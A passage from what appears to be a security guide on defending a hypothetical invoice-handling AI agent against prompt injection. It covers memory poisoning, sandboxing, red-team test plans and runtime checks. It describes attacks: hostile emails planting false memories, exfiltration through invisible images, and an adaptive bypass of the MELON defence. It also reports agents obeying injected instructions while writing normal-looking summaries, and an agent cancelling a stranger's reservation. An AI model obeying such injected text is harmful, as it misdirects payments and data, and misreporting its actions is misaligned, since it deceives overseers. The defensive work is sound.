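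Those results came from an open-weight Qwen model. With GPT-5.5, only five of the 16 attacks worked against OpenClaw, whereas six of the original seven still worked against IronClaw. The paper concludes that the choice of model had a negligible effect on a substantial share of the attacks. That understates how much the model mattered for OpenClaw, although the researchers did little to adapt the attacks to the stronger model.

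The analogy doesn't hold for separating instructions from data. A processor can mark an area of memory as data and block execution of anything in it, but a language model can't do the same with part of its context. Pirch and colleagues therefore consider defences against prompt injection useful but not a security boundary, and want other code to enforce the rules.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* identifies two more differences. The first is that a phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance, whereas an agent receives its task in ordinary language and the task may change along the way. In the redesigned invoice system, this applies only to the drafting agent. The second difference, which affects the company more, is that a kernel can detect that a program is opening a connection to the payment system but cannot check whether the account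 number it sends is correct, so even with a sandbox the company needs the rule that account numbers come only from the register.

### Memory as stored untrusted input

A note that an agent saves from a supplier's email is still untrusted content, even in the company's own storage. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely claims the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may save the claim as a preference and forward every later invoice, even after the email has left its context.

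If an agent retrieves a false note in a later run and acts on it, the agent may record what it did in a new entry that repeats the false claim. Deleting the original note does not remove the new entry.

In the SpAIware attack on ChatGPT's Mac app, hostile text in a document or web page added instructions to the app's stored memories. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker by loading an invisible image, a method much like EchoLeak's.

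To measure this risk, Yang and colleagues joined AgentDojo tasks into 155 sequences of sessions and added hostile text to a single tool result in each sequence. All five memory systems they tested were susceptible. Tailoring the text to a particular memory system increased attack success by about 2–31%.

*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents without added defences. They scored 91–97% on clean tasks, but their corruption rates under attack were 55–67%. An agent's performance on ordinary invoices is therefore a poor guide to how it handles poisoned notes. Memory that kept the original text intact was the most vulnerable. Summarising the text weakened the attacks somewhat, and splitting it into separate facts weakened them more. Text from tools and other agents did more damage than text from users.

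Some earlier results probably exaggerate the danger. One attack reportedly planted false memories over 95% of the time, but according to *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), its tests used largely idealised conditions. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises studies that give the attacker direct access to the memory or the user's login. MemoryDojo's attacker controls only one tool result, about as much as a stranger could control by emailing the invoice agent. The weakness also exists outside research software. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) used outside content to plant false memories in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

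Telling the model to be careful about what it remembers worked inconsistently in those tests. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that existing injection defences only partly cover memory poisoning, and that agents that eagerly save and retrieve notes are better at long tasks but easier to poison. The owner should therefore start by storing less, then add four controls.

Source labels record which email a memory entry came from, and anything derived from the entry must inherit them, as in CaMeL and FIDES. Labels become less useful when a model summarises many entries at once, because the summary inherits every label and the owner can no longer use them to tell a safe entry from a risky one.

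With write approval, code accepts only certain kinds of entry, such as a date or an amount, and a person approves anything else. But Yang and colleagues point out that, in MemPoison's tests, filters that checked entries one at a time admitted records that became harmful only in combination with others or after a later trigger.

An expiry date limits how long a false entry can do damage. If the company pays a supplier monthly, a false note that lasts 90 days affects about three payments. Copies must keep the original's expiry date, or each one will give the false claim another 90 days.

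Finally, the company can keep separate memory for each user or, in this case, each supplier. An email from supplier A then can't affect how the agent treats supplier B, though it can still create false entries about A.

### The invoice agent's isolation

The hypothetical company applies these limits to each part of its redesigned system. It also moves the job of opening attachments from the sorting program to a separate reader that returns only plain text. Opening a stranger's attachment exposes the software that reads the file to attack, even if no model ever sees the text.

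| Part | Sandbox | Permitted connections | What remains after a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment reader | A new microVM for each email | None | Nothing |
| Sorting program | Container | Mailbox, model provider and the payment and reply programs' queues | A category, an order number, an invoice number and an amount, labelled with the source email |
| Payment program | Container on a separate host | Order database, supplier records, bank register and payment system | Dates, amounts and sources in the supplier's records |
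| Reply program | Container | Payment records and the mail server, for registered addresses only | A log of replies sent |
| Drafting agent | A new gVisor sandbox for each email | Model provider and the order system's MCP server, for one supplier | A draft for the clerk |

The payment program has its own host because containers on the same host share a kernel, and a kernel bug could let an attacker move from the sorting program to the payment program. Even if each microVM took a full second to start, 2,000 emails a day would add only about 33 minutes of computing time.

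The sorting program and the drafting agent reach the model provider through a proxy that adds the company's key. No program needs a shell, so the company removes it from every sandbox and doesn't need a list of allowed commands. The company stores the sandbox settings outside the sandboxes and requires a second person to approve any change to them.

The drafting agent can read only supplier records from the past 12 months. The check for duplicate invoices uses the payment system's own history, which doesn't expire.

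The company still has to confirm that these limits work by having a developer try, from inside each sandbox, to open a forbidden file, contact an unapproved address and change the sandbox's settings. The test copy of the system needs the same limits before anyone sends it a hostile email.

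## Testing against attack and deciding on release

The hypothetical company now has a test copy of its invoice system with the same sandboxes, permissions and network limits as the real one. Testers attack this copy before the real system handles any supplier's money. They look for attack paths missing from the map and for rules that don't work as written. They also measure how often attacks succeed where the company still relies on the model's judgement.

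### From the threat map to test cases

Testers turn each path on the map into a goal for the attacker, specific enough that a program can check whether the attacker reached it. For example, a program can use the mail server's log to check whether "the test mail server received supplier B's prices in a message to supplier A", but "the agent leaks data" is too vague to check.

Testers then place attack text in every source the agent reads. Hostile text can sit in the body or subject line of an email, an attachment, a comment field in an order, or a tool's description or result. Testing an attack on memory takes at least two runs, one to plant the false entry and a later one to see whether the agent acts on it.

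Each test case needs repeating, because the same attack can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, reran successful attacks from a public competition and found that many did not work reliably even on the model they had originally succeeded against. Ten runs will almost certainly reveal an attack that works half the time, but they have about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of missing one that works 5% of the time.

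The test program should score the agent's actions by checking the state of the test systems after the run. The agent's own account is poor evidence because an agent can follow injected instructions and then write a summary that looks normal. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer showed no sign of it, and participants still succeeded thousands of times.

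Using another model to judge the trace is convenient but adds errors. *INFUSE*, a benchmark for agents that work through a command line, compared its single judge, GPT-4o-mini, with human reviewers. The judge scored 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and it tended to miss successful attacks. A committee of three models from different developers scored 0.92.

Testers also run each legitimate task with and without the attack. Otherwise, an agent that refuses all work would get a perfect security score.

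The rules written in ordinary code should be tested separately, without the model. Testers feed the payment program the worst values a hijacked model could return, such as another supplier's order number or a negative amount, and check that the program refuses them. The code returns the same result for the same input, so one run per value is enough.

### Why a fixed list of attacks misleads

The easiest way to test an agent is to run a downloaded list of known injections against it, but the developers of the defence have probably seen the same list. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) examined five benchmarks and found that all of them used prepared templates, which don't adapt to what the agent's tools return.

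In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 recent defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of these defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. Some attacks came from programs that repeatedly wrote a text, scored how well it worked, and used the score to write the next one. One program used reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the attacks, and another had a model modify earlier texts. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants.

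| Kind of defence | Intended effect | Attack success rate after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO) | Extra text keeps the model on its task or makes it refuse | Over 95% |
| Training (Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta SecAlign) | The model learns to resist from examples of attacks | 96–100% |
| Filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor) | A separate classifier flags hostile text | 71% for PIGuard, over 90% for the others |
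| Hidden checks (Data Sentinel, MELON) | An extra task, unknown to the attacker, reveals whether the input changes the model's behaviour | Over 80% for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

The fixed attacks in AgentDojo had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against Meta SecAlign. A company relying on those figures would have expected these defenses to stop almost every attack.

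An attack on the MELON defence illustrates adaptation. MELON runs each task twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarise in the second run. If both runs make the same tool call, the call probably came from the untrusted text. The attack program reached a 76% success rate without details of this check. When given the details, it generated texts containing an instruction to ignore the hostile instruction when summarising, so only the first run made the harmful call.

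There are reasons not to apply these rates directly to the invoice agent. RPO and Circuit Breakers protect against users who want harmful information, which is not the threat the company faces. The researchers tested different defences on different benchmarks, so the rates can't be used to rank the defences. They also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and gave their program the filters' confidence scores, which a stranger sending emails would not see. Several of the researchers helped design CaMeL, so they have a stake in structural defences, though they checked every successful attack by hand.

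All 12 defences depend on how a model responds to hostile text, and none is a structural design like CaMeL or FIDES. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against trusting a filter or a carefully worded prompt to protect a payment, but not against a rule in code that takes account numbers only from the register. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

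A fixed list of attacks is still useful as a first check to rule out agents that aren't ready, but passing it proves little. After that, testers need to know exactly how the defences work and have time to write attacks against them. People should write some of these attacks, because on a selected set of cases the human participants together succeeded every time, while the program that mutates attacks succeeded in 69%.

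### A public competition with 13 models

Gray Swan worked with the UK AI Security Institute, NIST's AI centre and several model developers to run the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. Participants controlled one piece of text, such as an email or a code comment, and tried to make the agent take a particular harmful action. Over three weeks, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts to hijack 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against each model.

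The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still attacked Opus 4.5 successfully in 13 of the 37 main scenarios, and Gemini in all 37. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that call tools, as the invoice agent does, at 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for agents that operate a screen and 2.5% for coding agents.

Dziemian and colleagues regard these rates as an upper bound on what one injection can do, because participants saw the whole preceding conversation and knew which tool call to trigger. But the scoring lowered the rates. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those didn't count, mostly because its answer didn't meet other requirements, such as hiding the attack. A false payment does the same damage whether or not the agent mentions it, so the company should count both cases.

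The researchers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44–81% of the time, while none that had succeeded against the open-weight Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Testers who develop attacks on a weaker model to save money will therefore probably underestimate the risk to a stronger one.

The competition has since become a regular event. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026 and gives the American centre's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

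### What INFUSE and AgentDyn add

Competition participants find strong attacks but choose their own targets, so some models and scenarios get more attention than others. A benchmark tests every model on a similar set of cases. *INFUSE* combines 40 long tasks with 56 attacks hidden in places such as file names, settings and terminal output, and runs each task with and without attacks. In 26,220 attacked runs without added defences, the average attack success rate across 19 models was 19.6% according to a judge model and 15.4% according to checks on files and other traces of the action.

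The two measures can differ widely. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge reported 3.2% and the checks 11.4%. A spending limit also cut that model's runs short, and an agent that stops halfway may never reach the hostile text, so even the lower figure isn't evidence of resistance.

Whether an attack works also depends on the program around the model, so a company can't assume that a model's published attack success rate applies to its own agent. When the researchers replayed successful attacks on the same models inside two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, only 102 of 456 still worked. They didn't look for new attacks against these products, so the result doesn't show that the products are four times as safe.

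*INFUSE* also tested defences on a selection of particularly vulnerable tasks. Explicit warnings in the prompt reduced the attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, while two guard models, which judge whether text is malicious, left it at about 44%. A determined attacker would probably succeed more often than 14.3% of the time, because the attacks in *INFUSE* did not adapt to the warnings, and adaptive attacks overcame defences based on prompt wording in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

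*AgentDyn* (2026), the benchmark whose tasks include helpful third-party instructions, mainly tests whether a protected agent can still do its job. It has 60 user tasks and 560 attack cases involving GitHub, shopping and daily life. Nearly all the defences that had near-perfect results on older benchmarks performed poorly on this one.

CaMeL is the extreme case. *AutoDojo* reports that CaMeL's attack success rate and task completion rate on AgentDyn were both zero for every model, so anyone who looked only at the attack rate would have chosen an agent that completes no tasks. The result may partly reflect how hard CaMeL is to set up, since it needs extensive policies written for each environment. *AutoDojo* left CaMeL out of its own tests on this benchmark for that reason.

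### Whether better models are removing the problem

The best evidence that models are becoming more resistant to attack is the falling attack success rates that OpenAI and Anthropic publish. The competition data also support this for some model families. Of the collected attacks, 16% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and among the Claude 4.5 models the most capable was also the most resistant.

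The pattern largely disappears when models from different developers are compared. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's score on a difficult science test and its resistance to attack, and it could easily have been chance (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). In *INFUSE*, attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5 but only 8.4% against the smaller GPT-5-Nano. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest rate, 41.9%, compared with 17.6% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

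A more capable model can do worse at resisting injected instructions because it is better at carrying out whatever it treats as part of the task. GPT-5 often treated an injected instruction as a necessary preliminary step, followed it, and then finished the user's task, which it did in 94.3% of attacked runs. A weak model may lack the ability to carry out either the injected instruction or the user's task.

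*INFUSE* and the published competition results don't cover the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, so they can't refute the developers' figures. The most likely explanation for both sets of evidence is that training specifically against injection works, but general ability alone doesn't make a model resistant. A company can benefit from choosing a model whose developer does this training. It shouldn't assume that the next upgrade will be safer, or that a model that resisted nearly all earlier attacks will also resist an attacker who has studied the company's invoice system.

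### A test plan for the invoice agent

The figures in this plan are hypothetical. The company chooses six goals for the attacker. Ordinary code should make the first three impossible, while preventing the other three depends at least partly on a model's judgement.

| Attacker's goal | How the company detects success |
|---|---|
| A payment proposal to an account outside the register | A program compares the proposal with the register |
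| An email to an unregistered address | The test mail server's log |
| The drafting agent obtains another supplier's records | The order database's log |
| The right supplier gets a payment twice or too early | A program compares proposals with deliveries and earlier payments |
| A notice of new bank details lands in the wrong queue | A program compares the queue with the tester's label |
| A draft misleads the clerk | Three judge models flag drafts, and people read those and a random sample |

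The last goal is an exception to the rule about scoring actions, because a draft is all that the drafting agent can produce.

For each goal, the testers place attacks in five sources: email text, subject lines and sender names, attachments, order and supplier records, and tool descriptions and results. This gives 30 pairs. Some look impossible, but the testers run them anyway, since a success there would reveal a path that nobody had drawn. Each pair gets ten differently worded attacks, four adapted from public lists and six written by people who know the design. Each wording runs ten times:

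6 goals × 5 sources × 10 wordings × 10 repetitions = 3,000 attacked runs

The testers hide each attack in a copy of real old mail or records, and also run the agent ten times on the unaltered copy. That adds 3,000 clean runs, for a total of 6,000. At 30 seconds each, the runs take 50 hours of computing, or five hours with ten running at once. Writing the 180 new attacks takes two people about a week if each writes 18 a day.

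The 3,000 attacked runs contain only 300 different wordings, so they are not 3,000 independent trials. If none of the 150 wordings aimed at the first three goals ever works, the 3/n rule for trials with no successes gives an upper bound of 2%, so up to about one in 50 similar wordings might still work when someone runs it ten times. Real attackers won't choose their wordings at random from the testers' collection, so this bound may not hold for them.

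An average success rate can also hide a single wording that often works. Suppose attacks succeed in five of the 500 runs for one goal, a rate of 1%. If all five successes came from the same wording, that wording works about half the time, and an attacker who finds it can keep using it. The company therefore sets limits on the success rate for individual wordings as well as for the total.

### Deciding on release

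The agent's owner and the head of accounts agree on the thresholds before testing begins. If they set the thresholds after seeing a result of 3%, they would be tempted to justify accepting it.

- **Goals that code should block:** no successes in 1,500 runs. A single success stops the release until the developers find the faulty rule.
- **Goals that depend on a model:** at most 15 successes in 1,500 runs. Any wording that works once gets another 100 runs and may succeed in no more than five.
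- **Ordinary work:** no wrong payment proposals in the clean runs, and at least 90% of routine emails handled without a clerk.
- **Work under attack:** a completion rate no more than three percentage points below that of the clean runs.

When the system fails, the developers fix it, and the testers write new attacks for the next round. A fixed list of attacks becomes misleading because repeating it would mainly show that the developers had blocked those particular sentences.

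The owner can check some release conditions with a yes or no rather than a success rate. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre issued interim guidance on agents in August 2026. According to Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment*, the guidance calls for a unique identity for each agent, minimal permissions with short-lived credentials, no network access by default, tamper-proof logs, and a way to halt an agent immediately. The owner should refuse release if any of these is missing.

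Passing the tests earns the system a limited start:

| Stage | What the system may do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks in parallel | Process real mail, while clerks work as before and nothing the system produces takes effect | No wrong proposals among about 3,000 |
| Four weeks, small group | Propose payments of up to €1,000 to 50 long-standing suppliers, with a clerk comparing each one with the invoice | No wrong accounts, and an explanation for every wrong amount |
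| Eight weeks, known suppliers | Propose payments of up to €10,000 to suppliers with a year's history | The same, and clerks report no growing backlog |
| Full service | All the approved work | None, but certain changes require new tests |

Unlike the laboratory runs, the parallel stage uses thousands of different emails that nobody chose for the test. If all 3,000 proposals are right, the rate of ordinary errors is probably below 0.1%. The early stages provide little evidence about attacks, because there may be no attacker in those weeks. Their payment limits are meant to keep the loss small if there is one. If a payment proposal names an account outside the register, the system goes back to running in parallel.

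### What forces a new test

A test result applies only to the combination of model, instructions, tools and surrounding code that was tested. The company repeats all 6,000 runs when it changes the model or the drafting agent's framework. When it changes the instructions or a tool description, it runs each of the 300 wordings and each clean copy only once. If someone adds a tool, a permission or a source of text, the owner first updates the map, because the new path may need a goal that isn't in the old plan.

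New information from outside the project can also make a test result obsolete. When researchers publish a new kind of attack, the testers write versions of it for the invoice system. After a real incident, they add the attack that worked and several variations to the test set.

The model provider may change the model without announcing it, so the company also runs 30 of the attacks and 100 old emails every week. This sample is too small to measure a low attack success rate, but it can reveal a large shift in behaviour. The company also runs a full test with new attacks every quarter to check for slower changes.

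### Standards an assessor can use

A customer, insurer or auditor may want an outside opinion on these tests. NIST doesn't yet offer a finished standard for this, but it is preparing control overlays. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes these as fully specified sets of security controls adapted to a particular use. They draw on SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of controls. NIST has proposed one overlay for single agents and another for multi-agent systems.

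Neither agent overlay was available when NIST updated the project's page on 20 October 2026. The page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists only a concept paper from August 2025 and a January 2026 outline of an overlay for predictive AI, which doesn't cover agents. The update changed the project's name from COSAiS to COSIS. Until the agent overlays appear, an assessor can use SP 800-53 itself but has to decide which controls matter for an agent.

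AIUC-1 is a private standard for agents, and companies can already obtain certificates for it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while an accredited audit firm collects the evidence. Schellman (2026), which became the first such firm in February, says certification involves thousands of attack scenarios based on real incidents, with new tests every quarter. Sensiba (2026) announced its accreditation in November. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, partnered with AIUC in October on an assurance certification for AI systems and agents.

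AIUC certifies agents and also sells insurance for them. Insurers have a reason to test strictly because they pay for failures, but selling certificates also gives AIUC a reason not to turn customers away. A large number of scenarios doesn't guarantee a thorough test, since thousands of fixed attacks can miss what a few attacks adapted to the agent would find. An assessor should ask whether the testers knew the agent's defences, how often they repeated each attack, and how many legitimate tasks the agent completed under the same settings.

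AIUC-1 is probably most useful to the invoice company when it buys a platform or a ready-made agent from a vendor. The vendor's certificate can't cover the rules that the company wrote for its own bank register. To check those rules, an assessor needs the company's test plan, the traces of the failed runs, and a few days to attack the test copy.

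## Checking the agent's actions while it runs

Even after thorough testing, nobody can predict which emails will be hostile, so the company needs checks that run on every email and every proposed action. Ordinary code already makes most of the decisions in the company's redesigned system, so it is easier to show what each check adds using the hypothetical original agent, which read the mail itself and chose every tool call.

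### One payment call and six checks

Suppose an attacker poses as the packaging supplier and emails an invoice for order 7716. The attacker hides an instruction in the attachment to pay into a new bank account. The agent obeys and calls the payment tool with the right amount, €4,180, but the attacker's account. The company could place a check at six points.

| Check | What it examines | What it misses | Delay | Legitimate work it blocks |
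|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | The email's text, before the agent's model reads it | Unfamiliar injections, and false bank details in a polite email | Milliseconds | Emails that resemble attacks, such as a security warning |
| Guard model | The task and the agent's actions so far | Harmful actions that fit the task | About one more model call | Unusual but correct steps |
| Policy check | The tool's name and arguments | The reason for the call, and any fact that the rule leaves out | Usually under a millisecond | Cases that the rule's author did not foresee |
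| Human approval | Whatever the screen shows | Whatever the screen leaves out | Minutes, or until the next morning | Correct payments that look odd to the clerk |
| Execution | The program's credentials and permissions | Whether a permitted payment is correct | Milliseconds | Calls with an expired token |
| Output check | The tool's result or the agent's reply, before it goes any further | Harm that the call has already done | Milliseconds, or one more model call | Harmless replies that break a rule |

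The input filter might catch the hidden sentence in the email. If it doesn't, the guard model is unlikely to flag the payment, because paying invoices is the agent's job. A policy check that compares the account with the accounts department's register blocks the payment, whatever the email said. A clerk reviewing the payment would probably notice the problem only if the screen showed that the account was new. At execution, the payment system receives a valid credential and a request the agent is allowed to make, so checking those would not stop the payment. An output check comes too late to stop it, but could block a reply telling the attacker that the money is on its way.

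### Input filters and their false alarms

Meta uses LlamaFirewall, an open-source set of checks for agents, in its own products. One part, PromptGuard 2, is a small classifier that scans text for injections. In *LlamaFirewall*, Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) report that it detected 97.5% of attacks in English, with false alarms on 1% of harmless texts. It takes 92 milliseconds to scan 512 tokens, roughly 400 words. A smaller version takes 19 milliseconds but detects 88.7% of attacks. Scanning 2,000 short emails a day with the larger version would take about three minutes of computing.

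The previous PromptGuard detected 21.2% of attacks at the same false-alarm rate. Part of the improvement comes from giving the classifier an easier task. The old version looked for any text that might redirect an agent, and it raised too many false alarms because it had no information about the agent's purpose. PromptGuard 2 looks only for explicit techniques, such as telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. Its 97.5% detection rate is therefore weak evidence that it would catch an email like the one in EchoLeak, which read like ordinary instructions to an employee. Nasr and colleagues found that attackers who adapted their texts got past an earlier PromptGuard test setup over 90% of the time.

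Even a good filter produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Let q be the share of emails that are attacks, d the share of attacks that the filter detects, and f the share of harmless emails that it flags by mistake. Then

share of alarms that are real = dq / (dq + f(1 − q))

Suppose one email in 10,000 is an attack, and the filter detects 95% of attacks with 1% false alarms. The invoice agent receives 10,000 emails in five days. In that time, the filter raises about 100 false alarms and has a 95% chance of flagging the one attack, so only 0.94% of its alarms are real attacks. If a clerk spends three minutes on each alarm, checking them takes about an hour a day and finds about one attack a week.

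Even with 100% detection, the share of real alarms would still be about 1%. For half of the alarms to be real, the filter could flag only about one in 10,500 harmless emails.

A larger share of alarms is real when an attacker sends many emails at once. If 100 of a day's 2,000 emails are hostile, the filter raises 95 real alarms and 19 false ones, so 83% of the alarms are real. The company can learn more from a jump in the daily number of alarms than from any single alarm.

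It also has to decide what happens to a flagged email. Deleting flagged emails automatically would lose about 20 legitimate ones a day. Sending them to a clerk to handle without the agent takes a few minutes, but legitimate emails, such as a supplier's invoice, aren't lost.

### Guard models that follow the agent's actions

AlignmentCheck, another part of LlamaFirewall, uses a large model to compare the agent's actions with what the user asked for. It raises an alarm if the agent seems to be pursuing a different goal. Chennabasappa and colleagues describe it as experimental. In Meta's own tests, it detected over 80% of hijacked runs and raised false alarms on under 4% of normal ones. At a 4% false alarm rate, the invoice agent's 300 payment runs a day would produce 12 needless interruptions.

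The researchers also applied both checks to saved AgentDojo runs from ten models.

| Check | Attack success rate | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

PromptGuard 2 barely reduced the number of tasks the agents completed, but it let through more than two fifths of the attacks that succeeded without it. With both checks, the agents completed about a tenth fewer tasks than with neither.

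These results are probably too favourable. All the attacks used the same template, and Chennabasappa and colleagues acknowledge that PromptGuard 2 might not be enough against more varied ones. They also counted an attack as prevented if a check raised an alarm at any point in the run, even after the harmful call.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025) got a much worse result on the same benchmark. In *Progent*, they tested PromptGuard 2 and two other detectors and found all three ineffective, with many false alarms and missed attacks. Each team was presenting its own defence and set up its tests differently, so a company can't use either result to predict how well a detector will work on its own mail. The more recent *INFUSE* tests support the *Progent* result, since two guard models failed to stop most of the attacks that succeeded without them.

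Checks on output can be more reliable when the output has a strict format. CodeShield, also part of LlamaFirewall, looks for insecure patterns in model-written code. On hand-labelled samples, 96% of its alarms were correct, and it found 79% of the insecure code. It usually takes under 70 milliseconds, although about one case in ten needs a deeper scan that can take over 300. The invoice agent writes emails, which have no strict format, so code can enforce only simple rules on them, such as removing links or holding a reply that contains another supplier's order number.

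### Policy checks: how Progent's rules work

Progent checks every tool call against a list of rules in ordinary code. Each rule has four parts:

- **Effect:** allow or forbid.
- **Tool:** the function that the rule covers.
- **Conditions:** tests on the arguments, such as a maximum amount, a list of permitted values or a text pattern.
- **Fallback:** what happens to a blocked call. Progent can end the run, ask a person, or return a message so that the agent can try something else.

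Progent checks its forbid rules first, then its allow rules. It blocks any call that matches no rule, so a missing rule stops the agent from doing some of its work but doesn't create a security hole.

Three hypothetical rules for the invoice agent, in simplified form, could look like this:

```
forbid propose_payment when amount > 10000
       fallback: ask a clerk
allow  propose_payment when order = 7716 and amount = 4180
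       and account = [account in the register]
allow  send_email when recipient = [supplier's registered address]
```

Progent's conditions compare arguments with fixed values and can't look anything up, so ordinary code has to fill in those values from the order database and the bank register when the agent opens an order. The attacker's account doesn't match the register, so no rule allows the call, and Progent blocks it. For an order worth €12,000, the first rule would apply before the second and send the payment to a clerk, even if everything matched.

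These rules also block legitimate work. If the supplier delivers part of the order and invoices €3,900, the amount no longer matches. The company could allow any amount up to €4,180, but then a false invoice for €3,900 would pass as well. A more precise rule would compare the amount with what the warehouse has received.

#### Letting a model write the policy

The invoice agent does the same job in every run, so people can write its rules by hand. For a general assistant, whose task changes each time, Progent can have a model write the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read any untrusted content, and propose changes as results arrive.

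Suppose a user asks an assistant to do what Alice's latest email says. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to Slack, so the model proposes to allow reading mail and posting to Slack. A hostile email could prompt a similar proposal, such as one to allow forwarding the inbox to a stranger.

Progent distinguishes changes that remove permissions from changes that add them. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

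A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can all be true together, checks whether the proposed policy P′ would allow any call that the current policy P does not. If it would, the change needs approval. An injection may fool the model that writes the policies, but it can't add a permission unless the approver agrees.

#### What Progent achieved

With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks as before. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Manually written rules based on more knowledge of the tools stopped all of them.

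The 1.0% attack success rate comes from a setting that imitated a careless user by automatically approving every added permission. The guarantee about added permissions helps only if someone can refuse them, so this rate measures how well the model wrote the policies. When Shi and colleagues kept the first policy unchanged for the whole run, attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time. Refusing every added permission gave a slightly lower rate than approving them all, and having a person review them reduced it to zero.

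Only 6% of the policy changes on AgentDojo needed approval, which Shi and colleagues consider a small burden. It may be small for one person's assistant, but the invoice agent makes about five tool calls in each of its 300 daily payment runs. If every result led to a policy change, the company would have about 1,500 changes a day and, at the same 6% rate, about 90 approval requests. The company therefore has good reason to write its rules by hand.

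Hand-written rules can be wrong, though. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on its policies being correct and complete, and that hostile tool results may lead to looser policies. The second criticism seems to concern an earlier version of Progent, but it still applies wherever someone approves every request.

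Progent also can't stop an attack that uses only permitted calls, or one that changes only the agent's text. For example, Choi and colleagues' forged data got past it in some tests. A company can run Progent as a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers without changing the agent's code, but calls to the agent's built-in tools then bypass the check.

The second rule above would also allow the same €4,180 payment twice, because each call satisfies it. The invoice agent's rules therefore need access to a record of earlier payments. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) criticises conventional policy engines for judging each request separately. An agent that has read confidential records may need to lose its right to send external emails for the rest of the session, even though reading the records and sending an email are each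 acceptable alone.

### Human approval and its limits

Checking 300 payments a day at two minutes each would take a clerk ten hours. The company would have to hire a second clerk or have the first check less carefully.

Fixed rules can reduce the clerk's workload by clearing payments that need no judgement. Suppose a payment qualifies if the order, delivery and amount match, the amount is under €10,000, and the supplier's bank account has not changed for 90 days. If 90% of payments qualify, the clerk releases those 270 together and spends one hour examining the other 30.

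An attacker who learns the rules will try to stay within them, for example by sending many small invoices. A weekly cap on the total cleared for each supplier limits the damage. The clerk can also check three randomly chosen cleared payments each day, which takes six minutes and may reveal a mistake in the rules.

Invariant Labs and NIST warn that people who see too many approval requests stop reading them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists human error as a separate security principle and counts it as a factor in two of the eleven real attacks it analyses. These warnings are credible, but they don't measure how often the company's own clerk would miss a false payment.

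The perfect result for human review in Progent's experiment is also a poor guide to how well review would work in everyday use, because someone reviewing policies in a security experiment probably expects attacks, while a clerk may go months without seeing one.

The company can measure the clerk's miss rate by adding one false proposal a day to the queue, marked so that the payment system will never release it. If the clerk catches all 50 in 50 working days, the miss rate is probably below 6%, by the 3/n rule. The daily test also gives the clerk a reason to keep looking. The false proposals have to resemble likely attacks, because a clerk who catches absurd amounts may still miss a changed account number.

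What the payment screen shows may matter as much as the clerk's attention. An agent may base its explanation on forged data, as in Choi and colleagues' attacks, and that explanation can then make a false payment look more reasonable. The screen should therefore take its facts from the order database and the bank register, and show any differences at the top.

### Fixed rules or an AI supervisor

Gartner uses the term "guardian agents" for AI systems that supervise other agents. A guardian agent could read 200 drafts in a few minutes and flag an action that no rule covers. Bird's gym agent, for example, cancelled a stranger's reservation using a function the booking software provided. A fixed rule would have prevented this only if someone had anticipated the case, whereas a guardian agent might have flagged the cancellation because Bird had not asked for it.

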